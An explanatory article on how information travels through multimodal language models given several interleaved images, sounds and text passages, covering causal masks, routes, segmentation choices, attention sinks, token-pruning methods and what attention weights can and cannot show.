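# How information flows across several interleaved inputs in multimodal language models, and how it is measured

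## Interleaved inputs and the routes open to an answer

A multimodal language model takes in pictures, sound or video along with text and replies in text. An interleaved input is a prompt that places several independent media items among passages of text. For example, a doctor might paste three scans between paragraphs of notes and ask which scan shows a change, or a birdwatcher might send four photographs and a recording and ask which bird is singing.

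To answer, the model has to carry content from the right item to the position where it predicts the first word of its reply. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have a fairly consistent account of the path this content takes when the prompt has one image or one video. Work on prompts with several items is recent. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) note in *From Senses to Decisions* that earlier studies of multi-image prompts had described how models behave and fail, but had not examined how information flows inside them. The path matters because a model that ties the question to the wrong image then answers from the wrong evidence, as Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*.

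### From pictures and sound to tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens. Each text token is a word or part of a word, which the model converts into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Images and audio must also be converted into vectors. Most models do this with the three parts that Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*: an encoder, a bridge module and the language model itself. The encoder is a separate network, already trained on images or audio, that turns the raw input into a series of vectors. The bridge, or projector, is often only a few simple layers, and it maps the encoder's vectors into the space the language model uses for text.

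Much of the evidence on interleaved inputs comes from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). Its vision encoder cuts a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. In Suharitdamrong and colleagues' experiments, a standalone image took up to 576 tokens, in a 24 by 24 grid. For sound, the model first computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the recording has in each frequency band over time. The audio encoder then produces one token for roughly every 40 milliseconds, so a ten-second clip becomes about 250 tokens, while a one-sentence question may have twenty or thirty.

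These counts vary considerably between models. Gemma 4 lets the user cap an image at 70 to 1,120 tokens (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026), and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a model that uses one audio token for every 160 milliseconds of sound. A few recent models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, for example, feeds patches of pixels and slices of raw waveform into the language model after little more than a single matrix multiplication.

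Every front end produces a single sequence of vectors, in which 576 consecutive vectors may represent a photograph and the next 20 a sentence. A segment is a run of tokens from one source.

### Layers, hidden states and the causal mask

The language model passes this row through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. The vector at a given position after a given layer is that token's hidden state. A standard layer has an attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately. In such a model, information from a picture can reach the tokens of a question only through attention, so studies of information flow concentrate on it.

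Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the mechanism in its present form in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each hidden state the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the tokens that are visible to it, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

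$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}+M\right)V$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. When one token has a large weight on another, researchers say it attends to, or reads, the other token. This means only that a share of the other token's value vector goes into the first token's result.

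The matrix $M$ is the mask. Its entries are zero where the model's design permits a link and minus infinity where it forbids one. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, a forbidden link gets no weight. Suppose a token attends to three others with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the mask forbids the link to the highest-scoring token, its weight goes to the other two, whose weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

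A causal mask sets the attention score from a token to any later position to minus infinity, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Language models need this mask because they generate text from left to right. The order of the items in a prompt therefore determines which items can receive information from which others.

Each layer runs many attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The layer adds the heads' combined output to each token's existing hidden state rather than replacing it. Park and colleagues stress that a head's attention weights show where it reads from, but what it passes on also depends on its value vectors. A head with nearly all its weight on the right image may therefore not pass on enough information to identify that image.

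The model predicts its reply from the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In a multiple-choice task the prediction is a single letter, so there is a well-defined question of which chain of segments carried the information that determined the letter to that position.

### Three layouts

The simplest layout is one image followed by a question. The image tokens cannot attend to the question because it comes later. The image can affect the answer by only two routes. In the direct route, the last token attends to the image tokens. In the text-mediated route, the question tokens first pick up visual information from the image tokens, and the last token then attends to the question tokens.

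A video with sound is a second layout, in which the model has to align frames and audio from the same stretch of time. Qwen2.5-Omni cuts the stream into two-second chunks and places each chunk's visual tokens before its audio tokens, with the question after the whole stream. The audio tokens can therefore attend to the frames of their own chunk, and the frames of the next chunk can attend to that audio, so information can pass in both directions between sight and sound as the video goes on. The successor model, Qwen3-Omni, drops the fixed chunks and instead aligns frames and audio using position labels tied to absolute time (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025).

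In the third layout, the interleaved one, several independent items appear within text, and nothing aligns them in time. The items may differ in kind, and the text may be split, with part before an image and part after. Segments also have no fixed position, so a question that ends the prompt in one sample may appear in the middle of the prompt in another.

### Four images, a question, a sound and four letters

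Suharitdamrong and colleagues took their interleaved prompts from AV-Odyssey, a benchmark that mixes images and audio clips. In a typical one the model sees photographs of four musical instruments, then text asking which of them best matches a sound, then the sound, then the answer options. The four photographs are the candidates and the audio clip is the reference. This order of candidates, question and reference covers 77% of the 1,304 samples that they selected. The causal mask opens and closes the following links:

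| Segment | Can read | Cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | System prompt | All other candidates, question, reference, option letters |
| Second to fourth candidates | System prompt and the candidates before it | Later candidates, question, reference, option letters |
| Question | System prompt, all candidates | Reference, option letters |
| Reference | System prompt, all candidates, question | Option letters |
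| Option letters | All of the above, and earlier option letters | Later option letters |
| Last token | Everything | Nothing |

The table slightly simplifies the published example. There, a few words of the request come before the photographs, so information from those words can reach the candidates.

Even so, we can tell without any experiment that the tokens of the photographs and the question contain no information about the reference sound, because it comes after them. Any comparison between picture and sound has to happen in the reference's tokens or later. If the reference came first, as it does in about a tenth of the selected samples, each photograph's tokens could incorporate information from the sound directly, and the comparison could begin there.

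The mask leaves far more open than it closes. Treat the four candidates as one block. Between them and the last token lie the question, the reference and the option letters, and a route may pass through any selection of these in order, which gives $2^3 = 8$ routes:

- Candidates → Last, the direct route
- Candidates → Question → Last, the counterpart of the text-mediated route for a single image
- Candidates → Reference → Last, where visual content travels through audio tokens
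- Candidates → Option letters → Last
- four longer routes, up to Candidates → Question → Reference → Option letters → Last

The question's content has four routes to the last token, and the reference's content has two. If each photograph and each letter counts as a separate segment, nine segments lie between the first photograph and the last token, so that photograph's content has $2^9 = 512$ possible routes. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has enough layers for any of them, because each layer can move content by one step, the longest route has ten steps, and the model has 48 layers. The same content can also take several routes at once, because different heads can carry it to different places in the same layer.

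A model may also make little use of an open link. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B the same speech recordings preceded by different pictures and instructions. The audio tokens could read all of this context from the first layer on, but up to layer 12 their hidden states hardly changed with it. Their similarity to the states in a neutral context stayed well above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. The context had a clear effect only in later layers. The mask determines which routes are possible, but experiments are needed to find which ones the model uses.

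### Designs that settle part of the routing in advance

Some architectures rule out certain routes before training begins. The best-known early case is Flamingo (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022). It keeps images outside the token sequence and adds cross-attention layers, which let each text token attend to the 64 visual tokens of the image that appeared just before it. Information from earlier images can reach that token only through the text that followed them, by way of the language model's ordinary attention. If a question follows four images, it attends directly to the fourth and receives information about the other three only through the intervening text. Alayrac and colleagues found that this worked better than letting text attend to all previous images. It also allowed a model trained on at most five images per sequence to benefit from as many as 32 examples in a prompt.

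In Flamingo, information from every image except the latest must thus pass through earlier text tokens. Images also can't exchange information inside the language model, because its layers never update the visual tokens. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) tried a similar scheme on video. Text tokens could attend only to the latest frame, so anything the model retained from earlier frames had to pass through marker tokens placed after each one. The model still did surprisingly well on questions about the videos, so a few text-side tokens can carry a usable summary of a picture when no other route is open. Models of this type are now scarce. Böhle and colleagues call inserting image tokens into the text sequence the dominant approach, and it allows text tokens to attend to every earlier image.

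Models that use a single sequence still differ in their attention masks. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a small vision-language model in which image tokens can attend to the question that follows them, so their representations can include information from the text. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Gemma 3, the tokens of one image can attend to each other in both directions but not to a question that follows.

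Distance can also keep one input from reaching another. In five of every six layers, Gemma 3 and most Gemma 4 models let a token attend only to a window of nearby tokens. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that in these layers of Gemma 4, a question after a large image could not attend to the text before the image. When they shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, between a third and a half of the question's attention in those layers moved back to that text. With four large images in a row, the same limit would cut the question off from the earliest images in most layers. Qwen3.8-Omni departs further from the standard design. Some of its layers compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, and its attention layers read only selected blocks of earlier tokens.

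Routing can be tested most clearly in a model with full attention under a plain causal mask, where each token can attend to every earlier one and training alone determines which links matter. In such models, studies of a single image or video have found one main route, from the input to the question and from the question to the last token. The central question is whether that route holds for every layout or whether models use other routes when given several inputs. Suharitdamrong and colleagues report two parallel routes for their interleaved prompts.

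A single-image prompt can't show why the question collects the visual content. The question is text, states the task, and comes after the image, and any of these could be the reason. The musical-instrument prompt separates them because the question still states the task, but a sound follows it.

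## Choosing the prompts and dividing the sequence into segments

Before measuring, a researcher has to choose a set of prompts and decide which tokens to group into segments. Both choices limit what the researcher can find. The prompts can also change the route information takes through the model. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found this in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* when they varied the pictures and the form of the answer.

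### Letters, words or sentences

Suharitdamrong and colleagues ask the model to answer with a single letter. Because a letter is one token, they can track a single probability and check unambiguously whether the answer is right. Letters can also stand for answers such as "third image", which have no natural one-word form.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used short answers in words instead. When asked whether a door was made of wood or metal, for example, the model had to answer "wood" or "metal". A word may take several tokens, so the researcher must choose which one to measure. Zhang and colleagues got similar results from the first and last tokens.

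A less obvious problem with open answers is that the model's most probable answer may be a reasonable word that nobody planned for. Salazar and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open vision-language model, 400 drawings of a shape at the top, bottom, left or right, and asked where the shape was. When they compared only the probabilities of those four words, the model was right every time. But for 184 of the drawings, its most probable word overall was "center".

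Listing the possible answers avoids this, but it can change the route. When the same model had to name an object in one word without a list, information reached the last token directly from the image. When the prompt listed the candidate words, much of the information went through the text. Accuracy on photographs was nearly the same, at 98% and 100%, so it did not reveal the change. For questions about position, neither listing the answers nor rewording the questions changed the main route. A route found with multiple-choice prompts may therefore not hold for free answers, and Suharitdamrong and colleagues limit their conclusions accordingly.

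Another option is to compare the probabilities of whole sentences. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave models a video and two Italian sentences that differed only in a critical detail, such as whether a girl handed over a pizza before or after cutting it. On items about the order of events, Qwen2.5-VL picked the right letter 77% of the time but gave the right sentence the higher probability only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Wording seems to explain part of the gap. Without the video, the model preferred the right sentence in 82% of items where it contained "before" and 42% where it contained "after". Testa and colleagues still used sentence probabilities for their main experiments because they needed a probability for every word. The two methods' accuracies differed by at most three points on items about space and causes, so the problem is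 specific to items about order.

### Drawings, photographs and counterfactual pairs

Synthetic images offer the most control. Salazar and colleagues drew shapes on a white background, using six kinds of shape, six colours and a grid of fixed positions, so they could change one property and keep the rest the same. Photographs contain clutter, which can affect the route information takes. For questions about where an object is, information in Qwen3-VL-4B took the direct route with drawings and the text-mediated route with photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a busy scene the model may have to find the object before it can identify its position. A finding from drawings therefore needs to be repeated on photographs before it is applied to ordinary use.

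A counterfactual pair is two prompts that differ in one item and have different right answers. In the drawings, a circle can become a star of the same colour in the same place. For photographs, Salazar and colleagues mirrored the image, which swaps "left" and "right" without changing the objects, but this only works for left–right questions. For naming objects, they had to pair two different photographs, which is a weaker control because the background changes along with the object.

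Interleaved prompts need more care, because the two versions should differ in only one item and still have different correct answers. In the prompt with four photographs of instruments and one recording, replacing the violin recording with a drum recording changes only that item and the correct letter. Replacing the photograph of the violin would leave the recording without a match, and exchanging two photographs would change two items. The new recording should also produce as many tokens as the old one, so that everything after it keeps the same position in both runs.

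### Text that gives nothing away

If a model can answer from the text alone, its answers are weak evidence of how visual content travels. To prevent this, Park and colleagues place the photographs in their test set, ICIR-MCQ, among unrelated passages about coffee brewing, circuits and property. The model has to choose the caption that fits the image containing, for example, a zebra. All four captions mention zebras, so the word does not give away the answer. Only one image has the label "zebra", so the target is clear.

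The standard check is to remove the visual input and measure how far accuracy falls. When Salazar and colleagues substituted a black image, accuracy on the drawings dropped to about 25%, which is chance with four answers. On one set of photographs it was still 37%, so the questions themselves must have helped. The text alone helped more in Testa and colleagues' items about causes, because some explanations are more plausible than others. Qwen2.5-VL preferred the right sentence in 62% of these items without the video and 81% with it, where chance is 50%.

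### Balancing positions and letters

Park and colleagues place the target image in each position equally often and make each answer letter correct equally often. Half of their prompts have five images and half have six, so an attention head that always attends to the last image would land on the target in about 18% of prompts. If the target came last in half of the prompts, the same head would reach 50% and would appear to select the target image.

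An image's position and its answer letter also have to vary independently. If A always stood for the first image, a preference for the letter A and a preference for the first image would produce the same answers. In the AV-Odyssey examples that Suharitdamrong and colleagues print, the options list the images in shuffled order, which avoids this problem. Testa and colleagues assign their two sentences to A and B at random. Random assignment is balanced only on average, so with small samples it is better to use each assignment equally often.

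### Testing only correct answers

Most of these studies measure routes only on samples that the model answers correctly. If the model misinterprets the recording, a drop in its confidence after an intervention is little evidence of how it produces correct answers. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) also justifies this rule as a way to remove noise from random guesses. The rule removes wrong guesses but keeps lucky ones, which are common when accuracy is near chance.

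Suppose that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among four options. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

and the share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is

$$\frac{(1-k)/4}{a} = \frac{1-a}{3a}$$

On AV-Odyssey's Animal Recognition task, Suharitdamrong and colleagues report 61% accuracy when the model matches a sound to one of four pictures and 38% when it matches a picture to one of four sounds. If the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, about 21% of its correct answers in the first direction and 54% in the second are lucky guesses. These two percentages are calculated here from the reported accuracies. Each direction has about 100 samples, so in the second the rule would keep about 17 answers that the model knew and 21 that it guessed. These figures are rough because real models also have partial knowledge,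 for example when they can rule out two of the four sounds.

Guesses can distort the results in two ways. First, a guess does not depend on the pictures, so blocking a route from them should change it little. Including guesses in the average will therefore understate how much the model relies on that route when it is not guessing. Second, the guessed letter is the one with the highest probability, often by a small margin. Almost any disturbance will tend to lower that probability, so even an irrelevant route may seem to matter a little.

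The rule can also undo the balancing. Suppose each letter is correct in 25 of 100 samples, and a model can solve 17% of them and outputs A for the rest. Its accuracy is again 38%, but all 25 samples with the answer A pass the filter, and only about 13 of the other 75 do. The researcher would then mostly be studying the model's bias toward A. Counting letters and positions again after filtering easily reveals the problem.

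The best remedy is to use questions that the model can answer. Zhang and colleagues chose types of question on which average accuracy was above 80%, then kept samples that most of their models got right. Each model scored above 95% on the final set, partly because of this selection. The drawback is that the results apply to fairly easy questions.

A second remedy is to require correct answers to both members of a counterfactual pair, as Salazar and colleagues do. A model that always answers A can't pass, because the two correct answers differ. If we assume that the model either can answer both correctly or picks both answers independently at random, random picks pass 1 time in 16 instead of 1 in 4. The share of passes due to luck then falls from 54% to about 23% in the harder task, and from 21% to about 6% in the easier one.

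### Where to divide the sequence

A study can only find routes between the segments it has defined. Suppose that a prompt consists of a video, the text of a question and the option letters. If the question text and the letters are separate segments, the video's content can take four routes:

- Video → Last
- Video → Question → Last
- Video → Option letters → Last
- Video → Question → Option letters → Last

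If one block holds both the question and the letters, the last three routes all become Video → Block → Last. Cutting the links into or out of that block can't distinguish these routes, and it can't detect a link between the question and the letters because that link lies inside the block.

For videos with sound, Suharitdamrong and colleagues first treated the question and its options as one block and found a single route through it. When they divided the block, they found two routes that met at the correct option letter, one directly from the video and audio tokens and the other through the question text. Kim and colleagues made a similar division for silent video and found that the last token received information mainly from the correct option and little directly from the rest of the question.

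How the prompts are divided therefore affects the comparison between one input and several. Suharitdamrong and colleagues' main result is that a video has one route and interleaved items have two, but their interleaved prompts had separate segments for the question and the letters from the start. Part of the contrast arises because the video prompts were divided more coarsely. A fair comparison would divide both kinds of prompt in the same way.

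A segment's name can also be misleading. In Testa and colleagues' experiments, the "question" was only an instruction to choose the correct description. Preventing it from reading the video changed 5–9% of the model's choices, while doing the same to one of the two candidate sentences changed 11–25%. The instruction named nothing in the video, so collecting visual content there would have been of little use. Blocking a question like "What colour is the dog's collar?" might have a quite different effect.

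Tokens that belong to no segment are another weak point. Salazar and colleagues left the markers around images and between conversation turns out of their segments. When they stopped the last token from reading the question text, accuracy in Qwen3-VL-4B hardly fell, and they note that visual information may have passed through those markers. The model may also have switched to the direct route, and their experiment can't distinguish the two. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also exclude leftover text fragments from their interleaved analysis. It would be safer to give such tokens their own segment and test it like the others.

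Smaller segments, however, mean more links to test, and each link may carry so little content that blocking it has no clear effect. With the four candidates as one segment and the four letters as another, the instrument prompt has five segments, counting the last token, and ten possible links between them. With every photograph and letter separate, it has eleven segments and 55 links. It therefore makes sense to start with large segments and then divide those through which content seems to pass.

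### Separating role from position

A segment has a role, such as question or reference, and a position in the prompt. In the interleaved prompts that Suharitdamrong and colleagues analyse, the reference always comes after the candidates and the question. They found that the reference collects content from both, and they attribute this to its late position. But its role could also explain the result, since every candidate has to be compared with it. The two explanations can't be distinguished using only prompts in which the reference comes last.

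AV-Odyssey does contain other orders, but they are tied to particular tasks. Of the 161 selected samples in the order question, reference, candidates, 154 come from Instrument Recognition, while all 200 Animal Recognition samples have the reference last. A difference between orders could thus be a difference between tasks. The researcher has to rearrange the same samples, and two orders are enough for a first test:

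| Role | Last before the option letters | One place earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Candidates, question, reference | Candidates, reference, question |
| Question | Candidates, reference, question | Candidates, question, reference |

In both orders the question and the reference can read all the candidates, so the causal mask alone does not determine which of them collects the candidates' content. If position determines it, the question should become the collecting segment when it comes last, whereas if role does, the reference should still collect that content from its earlier place. Both could also contribute, in which case the size of the change would show how much each matters. None of the 1,304 selected samples has the order candidates, reference, question, so this test would require constructing prompts in that order.

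The prompts also need to control for the length and kind of input. A recording usually takes many more tokens than a question, so the reference might collect more for that reason alone. Replacing the recording with a short written description of the sound would remove both differences while keeping the same role and position.

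## Reading attention weights, and where they mislead

Attention is the cheapest thing to measure, because the model computes the weights anyway and one run per prompt provides them. For each layer $\ell$ and segment $S$, the researcher adds up the weights that the last token gives to the segment's tokens and averages the result over the $H$ heads:

$$a^{\ell}(S)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in S}A^{\ell,h}_{\text{last},\,j}$$

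Here $A^{\ell,h}_{\text{last},\,j}$ is the last token's weight on token $j$ in head $h$. The shares of all segments add up to one, and plotting them layer by layer gives the model's attention allocation.

Long segments get large shares of attention simply because they contain more tokens. In the instrument prompt, four photographs of 576 tokens each, a ten-second recording and a 25-token question total 2,579 tokens. If the last token spread its attention evenly over them, the photographs would get 89% and the question 1%, so it helps to report the share per token as well.

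The chart also covers only the last step of a route. Visual content that arrives by the text-mediated route counts as attention to text.

### A late jump in attention to video

Suharitdamrong and colleagues drew this chart for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B as it answered multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. Through most of the network, the last token attended mainly to the system prompt and the user's text, and its attention to video and audio faded. At layer 31, its attention to video jumped and stayed high through the final layer. Taken at face value, this means the model reads the video again just before it answers.

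To check, they removed links from layer 31 onwards and measured accuracy on AV-SpeakerBench, a set of four-way questions about people speaking in videos:

| Links removed from layer 31 on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42.24% |
| Last token to video | 42.24% |
| All text to video | 42.31% |
| All text to video and audio | 42.52% |

The differences are too small to count as improvements, but there is no sign that the model needed these links. The test rules out a large contribution from these layers, but it could miss a small one. On the same know-or-guess assumption as before, an accuracy of 42% means that the model answers about 23% of the questions without guessing. If late reading supplied the evidence for a tenth of those answers, removing it would lower accuracy by only about 1.7 points. Accuracy also misses any loss of confidence that leaves the chosen letter unchanged.

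The jump came from a few tokens, usually the first visual token of a frame. Their hidden states were much larger than those of most other tokens and peaked in the same three dimensions as the hidden state of a system prompt token that also draws heavy attention. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suspect such tokens may also explain a concurrent finding that audio-visual models combine visual and audio information in deep layers when they write captions. They did not test captioning, which may work differently.

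### Why some tokens attract attention regardless of content

Some tokens, called attention sinks, draw much attention because of their unusually large activations rather than their content. According to *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), the usual explanation is that softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head. In language models, much of it goes to the first token or to punctuation.

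Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found the same behaviour among image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, certain patches received high attention whether the word being processed was "knife" or "cup". Their hidden states had extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, which are also the extreme dimensions of the first token in LLaMA-2, the language model inside LLaVA. Kang and colleagues turned this into a score for a hidden state $x$ with $D$ entries:

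$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in D_{\text{sink}}}\left|\frac{x[d]}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}x[i]^2}}\right|$$

$D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of extreme dimensions, and a token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20. This LLaMA-2 model's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so in a token that scores exactly 20, a single entry accounts for about 10% of the hidden state's squared length.

When Kang and colleagues blocked attention from the text to the visual sinks, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a significant drop. The sinks mattered little because an attention head multiplies each weight by a transformed version of the token's hidden state, and for sinks this product was small. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.01 adds 0.005, half as much as a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 1.

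Zhang and colleagues compared ten vision-language models and found that the size of the hidden state separated visual sinks from other image tokens in some model families but not reliably in Gemma 4. They defined a visual sink as a patch outside the object that the question is about that receives at least 100 times an even share of attention. The direction of the key separated them in all seven models that had strong sinks. A visual sink's key points the same way as the key of the text token that is the main sink, so any query that matches one also matches the other.

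Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by editing keys. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. In four models with full attention, removing the shared direction from the real sinks moved the attention they had been receiving back to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three points, even though the attention map changed a great deal. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image token with the most attention was never on the object in question before the edit, but was on it in 47% of images afterward.

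Gemma 4 is an exception. Zhang and colleagues found that its sinks' value vectors are about as long as those of other tokens and supply most of the attention output in the affected layers. A researcher therefore can't dismiss a token as empty just because it behaves like a sink.

### Evidence that some sinks carry content

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, argue that Kang and colleagues' results mix two kinds of sink token. Some become sinks inside the language model, while others are already outliers in the vision encoder, where typically three to five tokens per image have vectors longer than 100 and most stay below 60. In LLaVA-7B, the encoder sinks had extreme values in their own set of dimensions (982, 2494 and 3263). Each encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for a sink formed in the language model and 0.15% for an ordinary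 image token.

To see what the encoder sinks contain, Luo and colleagues passed image tokens through the language model without letting them exchange information, and checked which words each token predicted. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the sinks predicted words for the main subject much more often than other tokens did. They also ran the model with only the encoder sinks as its visual input, or with only the remaining tokens. The model did well with the sinks alone when questions concerned a simple image as a whole, and it did better without them when questions concerned details in complex images.

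This establishes that the sinks contain a usable summary of the picture. It is weaker evidence that the model uses this summary when all tokens are present, because with only a few tokens left it has no other image information to use. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) also disputes the starting point, reporting that the language model largely ignores the encoder's sinks and develops its own. These are nearly identical across images even before the first layer (similarity above 0.95), so they can hold little information about any particular picture.

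Zhang and colleagues' comparison also suggests that the language model affects visual sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but use different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Visual sinks took 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. But the language model's family can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Omni also has pronounced sinks. Most visual sinks are probably empty in models with full attention, though in some of these models a few encoder outliers probably carry a rough summary. Because models may differ in this way, each one needs its own masking test.

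### Attention over several images

Pruning methods provide a practical test of whether attention identifies the image tokens that an answer depends on. They discard most image tokens to reduce computation, and many of them use attention to decide which to keep. FastV ranks image tokens by the attention they receive from other tokens in an early layer of the language model, and VisionZip ranks them by attention inside the vision encoder. If attention identified the right tokens, a pruned model should do almost as well as the full one.

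*RI-Prune* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods designed for one image retained 82.2% of accuracy on single-image benchmarks and 69.1% on multi-image ones. It also reports that attention from the question was higher for the first and last images than for those in the middle. With more images, attention moved towards an even split, which does not show which image matters. An even split is not necessarily a fault, since many multi-image questions require every image, but it makes attention a poor guide for choosing tokens.

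Lee and colleagues then measured how much each image token contributes to the answer. They "remove" a token by replacing its vector with zeros while keeping its place in the sequence. They track $\ell$, the score before the softmax for the token that gives the right answer. For an image token $v_k$, the leave-one-in score compares a run in which only this token remains with a run in which none do:

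$$I_{\text{LOI}}(v_k)=\ell(\text{only }v_k)-\ell(\text{no image tokens})$$

The leave-one-deletion score compares the complete input with one that lacks only this token:

$$I_{\text{LOD}}(v_k)=\ell(\text{all image tokens})-\ell(\text{all except }v_k)$$

Suppose the right letter scores 3 without image tokens and 8 with all of them. Adding only one patch of a drum raises the score from 3 to 4, so the patch's leave-one-in score is 1. Deleting that patch from the full input lowers the score only to 7.8 because neighbouring patches still show the drum, so its leave-one-deletion score is 0.2.

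For each pruning method, Lee and colleagues added up the scores of the tokens it kept and compared the total with that of the same number of randomly chosen tokens. When keeping 4.6% of the tokens, FastV and VisionZip did only marginally better than random selection on both benchmarks tested.

The two scores have limitations that matter for interleaved prompts. When the answer depends on comparing images, a token from one image may be useless alone and so get a low leave-one-in score. When several patches show the same evidence, deleting any one of them changes little. Adding up single-token scores can't recover evidence that depends on a combination. Both scores also track only the right answer's logit, so a change that raises the logits of all four letters equally counts as information even though it doesn't affect the choice. The scores also take a lot of computation, with more than 4,600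 runs for four photographs totaling 2,304 tokens.

Lee and colleagues' own method, RI-Prune, avoids attention altogether. It scores each token before it enters the language model, by adding three measures after putting them on a common scale:

- its greatest similarity to any token of the question
- its greatest similarity to a summary vector from another image, with 16 such vectors per image
- how well it represents a pattern that is uncommon within its own image

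It then keeps the same number of tokens from every image. The average accuracies on four multi-image benchmarks were:

| Tokens kept | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4.6% kept | Qwen3-VL-8B, 4.6% kept | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 1,700 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no pruning) | 63.1 | 68.2 | 50.3 |
| FastV (attention in the language model) | 44.9 | 51.9 | 33.8 |
| VisionZip (attention in the encoder) | 46.8 | 57.4 | 45.7 |
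| DivPrune (variety, no attention) | 48.4 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| RI-Prune | 50.7 | 63.5 | 45.4 |

These results are weaker evidence against attention than the token scores. On Qwen2.5-VL, random selection reached 40.1, while FastV scored about five points higher and VisionZip nearly seven. On LLaVA-OneVision, VisionZip was slightly ahead of RI-Prune. Part of RI-Prune's advantage also comes from its equal quota per image. When it chose from all images together, its accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 50.7 to 48.8. FastV may have scored poorly partly because it reads an early layer, where the question has had little effect yet on what the model attends to.

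Sinks probably contribute too. *SinkPruner* (2026) reports that sinks made up 14.23% of the tokens under a standard text-guided pruning method, and 3.85% when redundant image tokens were removed first. Attention in these models contains some information about which image tokens matter, but much less than people assume when they use it for pruning.

### Attention during step-by-step reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning produces many tokens before its answer, and each has its own attention weights. Li (2026), in *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks*, measured these weights in InternVL3.5-8B. For every generated token, Li added up the attention on each image and averaged it over selected heads in the first, middle and last layers. Attention to the images came in brief pulses, which often spread over all the images even when the text was about only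 one.

In one example, the model had to find another photograph of the same building. It wrote about the second image three times while attending mostly to the first, then wrongly identified the second as a match. Across 2,600 questions from the MuirBench benchmark, earlier images received more attention whatever the task. In RI-Prune, the last image also received more attention. RI-Prune measured attention from the instruction tokens rather than the generated text, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

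Li's remedy, PulseFocus, makes the model alternate between planning which image to examine and describing it. While the model describes an image, PulseFocus subtracts 2 from the attention scores of all other images before the softmax, which cuts their weights relative to the chosen image's to about a seventh of what they would otherwise be. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.9% on MuirBench and from 50.5% to 54.2% on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception tasks.

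It is unclear how much of this is due to attention. The larger gain comes from a version that Li labels by its limits on step length, and the results, which Li presents as preliminary, do not separate the effect of the new prompt format from that of the change in attention. Some of the scattered attention may also be attention to sinks in several images, because Zhang and colleagues found strong sinks in InternVL3.5-8B and Li did not remove them. The model also does not have to attend to an image while writing about it, because the image's content may already have moved into the question or earlier sentences.

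### What attention weights can establish

Doubts about attention as an explanation predate these models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts two studies from 2019. Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that led to the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often changed little.

If an attention weight is zero, no information passes directly between the two tokens in that head and layer. Small weights can still matter together, because 576 of them at 0.1% each add up to about 58%. A high weight shows only that the head could have read the token's content. Even if the head did read content from the right image, the model may still answer wrongly.

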